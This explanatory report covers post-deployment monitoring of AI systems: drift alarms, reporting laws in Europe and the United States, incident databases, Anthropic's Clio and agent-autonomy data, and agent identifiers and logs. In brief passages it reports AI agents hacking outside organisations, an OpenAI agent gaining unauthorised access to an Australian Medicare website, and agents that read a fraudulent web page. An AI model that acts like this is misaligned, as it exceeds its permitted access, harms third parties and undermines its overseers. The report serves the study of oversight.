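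Many changes in the data are harmless, such as when a lender attracts younger applicants whom its model scores just as accurately. In a recession, however, applicants may look the same on paper but default more often, and a monitor that tracks only the inputs would not detect the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring fraud models without true outcomes has such blind spots. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers statistical guarantees, but only under certain assumptions.

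When outcomes take a long time to appear, monitors can measure an earlier substitute. A lender might count missed first payments instead of waiting for defaults. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day readmission, but warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when true outcomes are expensive to obtain, which combines a few of them with many predicted ones. Suppose a second model reviews 10,000 decisions and estimates that the agent got 12% wrong. Staff then find the true outcomes for a random sample of 200 other decisions. The second model estimated that the agent got 10% of these wrong, but the true figure is 13%. Adding this three-point difference to the original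 12% gives a corrected error rate of 15%. The method works even if the second model is poor, but the 200 decisions must represent all the agent's decisions. A lender's approved borrowers would not, because they exclude the applicants it rejected.

The alarm that Zhang and colleagues use tracks the average error rate since release, so it can respond slowly to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 20%. The average takes six months to reach 12%. A cumulative sum chart avoids this delay by adding up the excess errors from every possible starting date and raising an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit.

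#### When staff act on the prediction

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows how acting on an agent's prediction can make the agent look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of returning to hospital within a month. Staff arrange follow-up appointments for all of them, and only 25% return. Someone who compared only these two percentages would conclude that the model exaggerates risk, when the appointments had prevented some of the returns.

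In simulations by Feng and colleagues, this kind of check was sometimes the first to detect a real fault and sometimes among the last. A hospital could randomise some follow-up appointments, or adjust for who received one. Adjusting is harder when staff trust the model, because few high-risk patients then go without an appointment. In the simulations, randomising sped up detection for only some kinds of fault.

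Retraining adds another source of error. If an agent learns from data that its earlier versions influenced, chance errors in one version carry over into the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that ordinary confidence intervals can then be much too narrow to capture the point where repeated retraining would settle.

Drift alarms detect changes in the agent's performance, not in its effect on society. Dolin and colleagues advise hospitals to track treatment patterns and patients' health as well, and leave the causes of failures to future work.

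### Choosing indicators and finding unexpected effects

Rao and colleagues report that experts at NIST's workshops named two common problems with indicators. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve them. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. Developers can limit both by choosing a few indicators before release and including some that they neither collect nor control. For robotaxis, the fire department's response times would usefully supplement the company's own crash figures.

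Frequent checks increase the risk of false alarms. If monitors test the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent has no effect. They can require stronger evidence at each check or use a method like Zhang and colleagues', which keeps the false-alarm risk within a set limit no matter how often they check.

A list of indicators won't include an effect that nobody foresaw. Monitors can look for such effects in complaints, in interviews with people who don't use the agent, and in school or health records. They can also search the data for groups with unusually bad outcomes, but some groups will look bad by chance. If the true rate of a harm is 10% in each of 100 groups of 1,000 people, the worst group will typically show a rate of about 12.4%, so monitors should treat such a result as a hypothesis and test it on new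 data.

### Collecting the data privately

Detailed records can identify people even without their names, for example from the times of their activities. Publishing only totals for large groups protects people's privacy better but may hide harm to a small group. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail.

Researchers can estimate a sensitive characteristic, such as race, instead of asking people for it. Coots and colleagues used the estimated probabilities as weights. A borrower with a 70% chance of being Black counted with a weight of 0.7 in the results for Black borrowers. As a check, they repeated the analysis after assigning each borrower to the most likely group.

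Surveys can protect individual answers by adding random noise. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the true rate can still be estimated. If 30% of people say yes, about 25% said it because of the second flip and the other 5% came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 10%. The noise makes small changes harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 132,000 people per group, compared with 14,700 without the noise.

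## Who records, who reports and who may look

The party that wants to measure an agent's effects rarely has the data to do it. A lender knows which applicants its model rejected but not which of them later went bankrupt, and the company that built the model may know neither. The table shows what five parties can usually see and why each might not report it.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see | Reason to stay silent |
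|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, versions, test results | What happens to people after a customer's decision | Lawsuits, trade secrets, lost sales |
| Deploying organisation | Each case, score and final decision | How the model works, other customers' results | Lawsuits, bad publicity, the cost of a repair |
| Regulator | What companies must report or volunteer | Effects that nobody has to report | Questions about why it did not act sooner |
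| Outside researcher | Public data, results from test accounts | Internal records | Loss of access, or a lawsuit |
| Affected person | Their own result | How the agent treated others, or that an agent was involved | Time, privacy, fear of losing the service |

A law that requires companies to report only the faults they know about gives them a reason not to look for faults, unless it also requires them to check. Under such a law, a lender that checks its records and finds 1,000 wrongful refusals has to disclose them and may have to pay for them, while a competitor with the same fault that never checked has nothing to report.

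### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners about these problems for their NIST guide, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and a broader group of 157. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the statements from both into six categories of monitoring:

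- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does the service run reliably?
- **Human factors:** how do people and the system interact?
- **Security:** can anyone attack or misuse it?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it have wide effects on people, and does it promote "human flourishing"?

Practitioners in the study complained that nobody had agreed on what to measure. They also could not agree on who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Companies along the supply chain each hold part of the information, and privacy law or promises to business customers can stop them from sharing it. Customers may also not want to pay for monitoring. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve a field study. These accounts can identify what practitioners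 worry about, but not how common each problem is.

The guide excludes society-wide indicators, which limits what the sixth category can achieve. A lender could count its refusals in each neighbourhood, but not how many people there can still buy a home. The exclusion is reasonable in a guide for individual organisations, since one lender cannot measure the combined effect of all lenders, but it means somebody else has to measure that effect.

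### Why incident reports miss thinly spread harm

An incident report records a single event in which an AI agent caused or nearly caused harm. It works well when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, because witnesses can see what happened. But suppose a lender's old model wrongly refused 10% of a million applicants and its new one wrongly refuses 11%. The new model wrongly refuses 10,000 more people, and none of the 110,000 can tell whether the old model would have approved them. If one in 1,000 complains, complaints rise from 100 to 110, which is about as much as such a total typically varies by chance.

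Only someone with records of all the applicants could detect the change. Rao and colleagues cite a paper by Paeth and colleagues that raises the same problem of harm that is "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

Public incident databases can't show how frequently AI agents cause harm, because they don't record how often people use each agent. The AI Incident Database publishes reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation. Each database has its own criteria, and all depend heavily on news coverage. If entries double in a year, there may be twice as many harmful events, twice as many agents in use, or more journalists writing about AI. The databases are more useful as a list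 of past failures that developers can check their own products against.

### Linking records that different parties hold

Thinly spread harm would be easier to find if somebody combined the parties' records, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They want governments to link three kinds of information:

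- *Model use*, meaning which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The companies that host models on their servers usually have this.
- *Application use*, meaning what people do with a particular product. Its developer has this.
- *Incidents and impacts*, from single accidents to changes in employment or income. These come from incident reports, surveys and official statistics.

Suppose a host's records show that one model screens 40% of job applications in a region. Suppose also that logs from the screening software show that the model gives low rankings to people who have taken a career break, and official statistics show that parents there are taking longer to find work. None of these records would mean much alone, but together they suggest a cause and identify a model to test. Researchers would still need a comparison, such as similar regions where few employers use the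 model.

Stein and colleagues sometimes expect too much from the links. They suggest, for example, that differences in how much men and women use AI could help predict economic disparities between them. But existing differences in men's and women's jobs could also cause a gap in use.

The position paper argues that governments should lead because companies have little incentive to publish the data needed for monitoring and outside groups cannot get it. A government could begin with voluntary requests, but the companies that agree may not be typical. It could also compel answers, as Britain's statistics office can under a 2017 law. Some data would reveal business opportunities to competitors. Other data may not be held in any one place, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware. The paper also calls for research on how well different kinds of monitoring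 work.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The table lists some of the main legal duties as of late 2026. Others include American crash reporting for automated cars and audit trails for trading.

| Rule | Who reports what to whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Article 73 does not require publication |
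| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | No routine publication of reports |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines assess their risks and pay for outside audits | Yearly | The reports, without confidential parts |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
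| US medical device rules | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | A searchable database |
| US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Most mortgage lenders report each application to the federal government | Yearly | Data on each application, without credit scores |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to monitor. Article 72 requires a provider, usually the developer, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system throughout its life. Police forces that use such a system don't have to give the provider sensitive operational data.

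Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Discrimination against loan applicants could therefore count, but the reporting deadline runs from when the provider or deploying organisation becomes aware of it, and neither will notice a small disparity unless it compares groups. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 73*, the provider must investigate and, before telling the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Draft guidance from 2025 would require the deploying organisation to report the incident if the provider does not answer it within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

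It is less clear when these duties begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as already in force for systems built into certain products. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that define "high-risk".

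The exemption for existing systems may matter even more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards. A credit-scoring system that a private lender introduces in 2026 could stay exempt as long as its design remains the same. This gives developers a reason to release systems early and avoid redesigning them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never modified.

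Even then, the duties will cover only some of the six uses. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring and tools that estimate a person's risk of offending, but not share trading or dating apps. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-safety law.

When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand data and fine companies for misleading answers. It must publish its decisions on violations but doesn't have to publish the incident reports behind them. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the code of practice also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

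In October 2026 it emerged that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. This account comes from Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

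#### Access to platform data

Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal right to request a company's internal data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The Commission had designated about 25 of these services by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). In August it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, and classed ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

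Under Article 40, a researcher who wants to study a systemic risk, such as harm to children's mental health, goes through three steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator and shows independence from commercial interests and a plan for protecting the data.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide whether to request the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the request would expose trade secrets.

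Researchers gained this right on 29 October 2025 (RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026)). Nearly seven months later, regulators and platforms were still meeting to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Platforms may also hand over less than researchers need, because the law never defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies interpret the term narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymised totals. These totals would be of little use to someone studying which profiles an algorithm showed to whom.

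A legal right is still worth having, because companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. X, formerly Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) describes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 does not cover lenders, parole boards or robotaxi companies, and the Commission has not designated any dating app.

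#### American duties

The United States has no general federal duty to report harm from AI. A 2025 White House memo, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to monitor their own high-impact systems, but it doesn't cover most police forces and parole boards, which belong to states or cities. Private companies' duties vary by industry. Regulation B, for example, gave lenders a reason to look for disparities until its effects test ended in 2026.

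The mortgage data are unusually good for studying effects on society because they include refused applications and the applicants' race. Anyone can compare refusal rates between groups or neighbourhoods. But the published data leave out credit scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a gap reflects differences in risk.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Overcharging millions of borrowers by a few dollars each would not meet that definition.

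New York City has a rule better suited to harm spread thinly across many people. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must publish the results of a yearly independent audit, which compares selection rates by race and sex. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so outsiders cannot tell which of those without a published audit broke it.

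### The legal risks of outside audits

Instead of waiting for a company's data, researchers can create test accounts or collect what its website displays, but this often breaks the site's terms of service. Some American researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination feared prosecution under the main federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in another case the next year.

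Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research critical of the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but the money and time needed for even a successful defence may deter a small research group.

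Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a safe harbour, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. This would make matched applications and test accounts safer for researchers to use, but it would not give them the internal records they need to learn what happened to real applicants.

### Drug safety as a model

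Drug regulators have a system for acting on reports. Stein and colleagues mention that the FDA combines doctors' observations with data on whole populations, and can then require new warnings or remove a drug from the market.

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects of drugs. American drug companies have 15 days to report one that is serious and unexpected. Analysts then look for a signal, meaning a pattern that deserves investigation. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose liver failure appears in 20 of 400 reports about one drug, or 5%, and in 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs, or 1%. The ratio is five. This does not mean the drug makes liver failure five times as likely, because the reports leave out people who took it without side effects, and a news story might have prompted extra reports. Researchers therefore compare similar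 people who did and didn't take the drug. If the study confirms the risk, the drug gets a new warning on its label, is restricted or is withdrawn.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went through all four steps in about a year. Trials before its approval in August 1998 found five cases of a dangerous bowel blockage among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 cases, and health officials told doctors to pause vaccination. A follow-up study confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000.

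AI agents would be harder to monitor this way than drugs or vaccines. Unlike a vaccine with a fixed formula, an agent may change every few weeks as its developer updates it, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A refused borrower usually cannot recognise a wrongful refusal the way a doctor can recognise a bowel blockage. Regulators can roughly estimate from sales and prescriptions how many people took a drug, but often nobody outside the company knows how many people an agent has affected. Most drugs affect mainly the people who take them, although antibiotics are an exception because their use breeds resistant bacteria. Agents often affect people who never chose to use them, such as drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

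Drug regulators also have powers that most authorities lack over AI. A company needs their permission to sell a drug, so regulators can require a monitoring plan before granting it and can withdraw it later. No American agency has such power over credit scores or parole tools.

Even in medicine, spontaneous reports are poor at detecting harms that are already common. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors already saw many heart attacks, so they had little reason to suspect the drug in any particular patient. A small rise in loan refusals or defaults would be just as hard to notice, so a reporting system for AI would also need regular comparison studies, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

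## General-purpose AI agents: what is known of their use and effects

General-purpose AI agents are built on large language models and work through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Developers have published a fair amount about what people use these agents for, but there is much less evidence about how that use affects users and other people.

### Why these agents are harder to monitor than a credit score

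The effects of a general-purpose agent are harder to measure than those of a credit score, which has one task and one main outcome that the lender can look up a year later. The same agent might compare mortgages and write to a landlord, and nobody has agreed on what to measure for either task. Even a single long task can be hard to evaluate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose goal is to continually hire the people who will contribute most to a company. It screens CVs, interviews candidates, chooses among them and later analyses how they perform. A bias in its choices could become entrenched before anyone noticed, partly because the agent also produces the evidence on whether it chose well. The worst effects might be apparent only in data from many companies.

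Records of what an agent does are also scattered across companies. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on another firm's model. The travel company can see everything the agent does, if it keeps records. The model's developer sees requests to the model but may be unable to tell which ones belong to the same holiday. The airline and the bank see only the requests that reach them. The agent may also start other agents to do parts of the job, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for detecting this. A second travel company may give the same model different tools and instructions, so the first company's experience may not apply to the second company's agent.

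The developer of an open model may have no way to see how people use it once they run it on their own computers. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, list this as one of five main obstacles to collecting information about the effects of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

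1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. It discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
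5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts can use Clio's results to find things they had not thought to look for. For example, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. This kind of coordinated misuse can be invisible in any single conversation.

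Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations often wander between topics, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

The evidence on privacy is less conclusive. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final results, and the researchers counted even details that could identify a village of 100 people as private. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how to extract private information from Clio's output.

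Clio's minimum group size protects individuals but also hides rare problems. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. In a sample of 100,000, a problem that affects one conversation in 2,500 appears about 40 times, so Clio discards it. A sample of a million would contain about 400 cases and might cost $490 to analyse, since analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But a larger sample wouldn't help if only 40 people had the problem in total.

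The published results also exclude business customers and anyone who uses Claude through its API, the interface for other software. Many agents run through the API, so the Clio paper covers chat more fully than agents.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies agents directly, using data from two sources. The data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, included complete sessions but few tasks other than programming. The API data came from thousands of customers, but only as single "tool calls" (actions such as running code or sending a message), which the researchers could not reliably link into sessions.

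Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch of work in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

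People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for problems. It argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

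This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users stopped the right actions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because compulsory approval would make its agents less convenient. A better test would be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many each group of users caught.

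The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The 0.8% is a share of actions rather than tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, and the study can't show how many tasks included one.

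Counting actions also exaggerates the importance of long tasks. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. Suppose a programming agent completes ten tasks with 300 actions each, and a refund agent handles 1,000 refunds with three actions each. Each agent accounts for half the actions, but the refund agent completes 99% of the tasks and deals with far more people.

Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions were real, for example whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered went through.

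### What usage data leave out

Usage data can suggest where to look for effects on employment. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations by the occupational tasks they resemble. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

If accountants hand a tenth of their tasks to agents, their firm might hire fewer trainees, take on more clients or let everyone go home earlier. The usage data could look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require payroll and sales records, and a comparison with similar firms that had not adopted agents.

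Usage data also omit effects on people who don't use the agent. Suppose a housing office can answer 1,000 complaints a week and receives 900. Agents make it easier to complain, and the office starts receiving 1,500 a week. A backlog grows by 500 a week, and tenants who need urgent repairs wait longer, whether or not they used an agent. The developer's records would show only that more people got help writing complaints.

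### The Partnership on AI review

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur or what the broader effects on society have been. Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded by technology companies, including several of those it reviewed. It assessed 13 organisations using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists all 13, including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

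The leading organisations have made significant progress since 2025 in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in sharing user feedback and research on effects, and in reporting incidents and policy violations. Other organisations have made limited progress in reporting incidents. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that people generate with their models or upload to them, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Companies also prioritise feedback about security risks over feedback about broader safety concerns.

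These ratings describe progress, so "significant" doesn't mean that the information is now good. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that they were most opaque about subjects including usage and impact after release. New indicators in the index may explain part of the fall. The two reviews are compatible because Partnership on AI rated the leaders separately, while the index's average includes companies that publish little.

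Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on confidential disclosures. These can help regulators act, but outside researchers cannot check them or combine them with other data.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Chan and colleagues discuss agent identifiers as one way to make the scattered records easier to connect. An identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent and may show which one. When an agent contacts a website, the identifier could be a short header sent with the request. It could point to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people or companies responsible for it. Designers have to decide which actions need an identifier, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved.

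An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank finds 300 suspicious payments from 300 customers' accounts. Agent identifiers link them all to agents run by one company. Without the identifiers, the bank might have treated the payments as 300 separate cases. A regulator asks the company to investigate, and it finds in its logs that every agent had read the same fraudulent web page. The company can then block the page and warn other customers whose agents visited it.

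Companies can monitor agents in real time and block an action without storing a log of it. This can enforce clear rules, such as a spending limit, but cannot detect harm that appears only later.

#### The cost to privacy

If an agent handles someone's email, money and medical appointments, its log covers much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such logs for surveillance, which may be easier than watching people directly because so much activity passes through the company running the agents. They suggest collecting detail in proportion to the risk and limiting who can see it. For example, researchers might receive only totals, while investigators would have to show a compelling reason to see a named person's records.

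Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but studying slow effects requires keeping them for years. Some business customers already use services that promise not to log their requests, and one such service, from Google, kept records for only 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. If a hiring agent's bias took three years to become apparent, investigators would need logs going back years. A possible compromise is to keep detailed logs for years only in areas such as hiring and lending, and to delete most others quickly.

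#### Agents without identifiers

Identifiers depend on cooperation, and someone who runs an open model can leave them out. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee very large deployments. Small deployments on private hardware would go undetected. Websites could block agents that lack an identifier, which would give honest operators a reason to use one, but an agent that passed for a human visitor would still get in.

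*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically, which might make their actions easier to trace than those of human agents. But it concludes that visibility remains limited, partly because agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Stein and colleagues want governments to support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Such standards could also help show which trading accounts use the same language model.

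Complete logs would show which people an agent had dealt with, but researchers would still have to find out what happened to those people and compare them with others to measure the agent's effect on society.

### Three cases from 2026

#### A volunteer software community

Volunteers decompile old video games, reconstructing the source code from the finished product, to study, preserve or modify them. A moderately sized game used to take a group years, but AI has made the work much faster. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the pseudonymous founder of decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, who wrote that AI could speed up decompilation "in a significant way" with proper guidance and review. The claim is credible because the founder made it while announcing that the site would close over how people were using AI.

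According to the founder, people had been copying volunteers' unfinished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little in return. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The site showed each project's progress as a percentage, which had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Then some people began using AI just to raise the percentage, an example of Goodhart's law.

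VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that the site's founder did not consider AI itself the main problem. The site stopped accepting new projects, but decompilation continues elsewhere. The evidence of harm to the community comes mostly from one well-placed person, and nobody seems to have counted how many volunteers left. An AI company's usage data would probably not have shown the harm, because the company would have recorded each copied project as successful programming.

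#### Answers about voting

Chatbots that answer questions about elections run on the same kinds of model as agents, though they are not agents in the full sense. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were inaccurate or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

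NPR reported in November that, according to Anthropic, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the ordinary website.

Other tests produced different figures. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have meaningfully misled voters. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026. CyberScoop reports that in the center's 2026 tests, which covered three states, the error rates of both models had dropped to zero, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The results evidently depend on the questions, the models tested and whether omissions count as errors.

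None of these tests measured the effect on voters, which depends partly on how many people act on a misleading answer without checking it. If a million people each ask one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, 59,000 people get such an answer. If one in 100 of them acts on it without checking, 590 make a mistake, and if one in five does, 11,800 do. Some of them would also have made a mistake after using a search engine. To estimate the effect, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, then test whether they know when and how to vote.

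#### Late notice of a breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed the breach in September (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI*, 2026). It said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that OpenAI had no indication of access to personal details (Mitchell, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

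The delay of about three months matters even if the agent did little damage, because until the government knew of the breach, it could not investigate it or check whether other websites had the same weakness. A legal deadline like the 15 days in some European and Californian rules would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after OpenAI discovered the breach. Detecting the breach sooner would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or by the website's operator, who might have noticed the agent earlier if its requests had carried an identifier.

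Australia's government said in September that it was considering mandatory reporting. In November it announced an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays within the government, which a reporting duty for companies would not fix.
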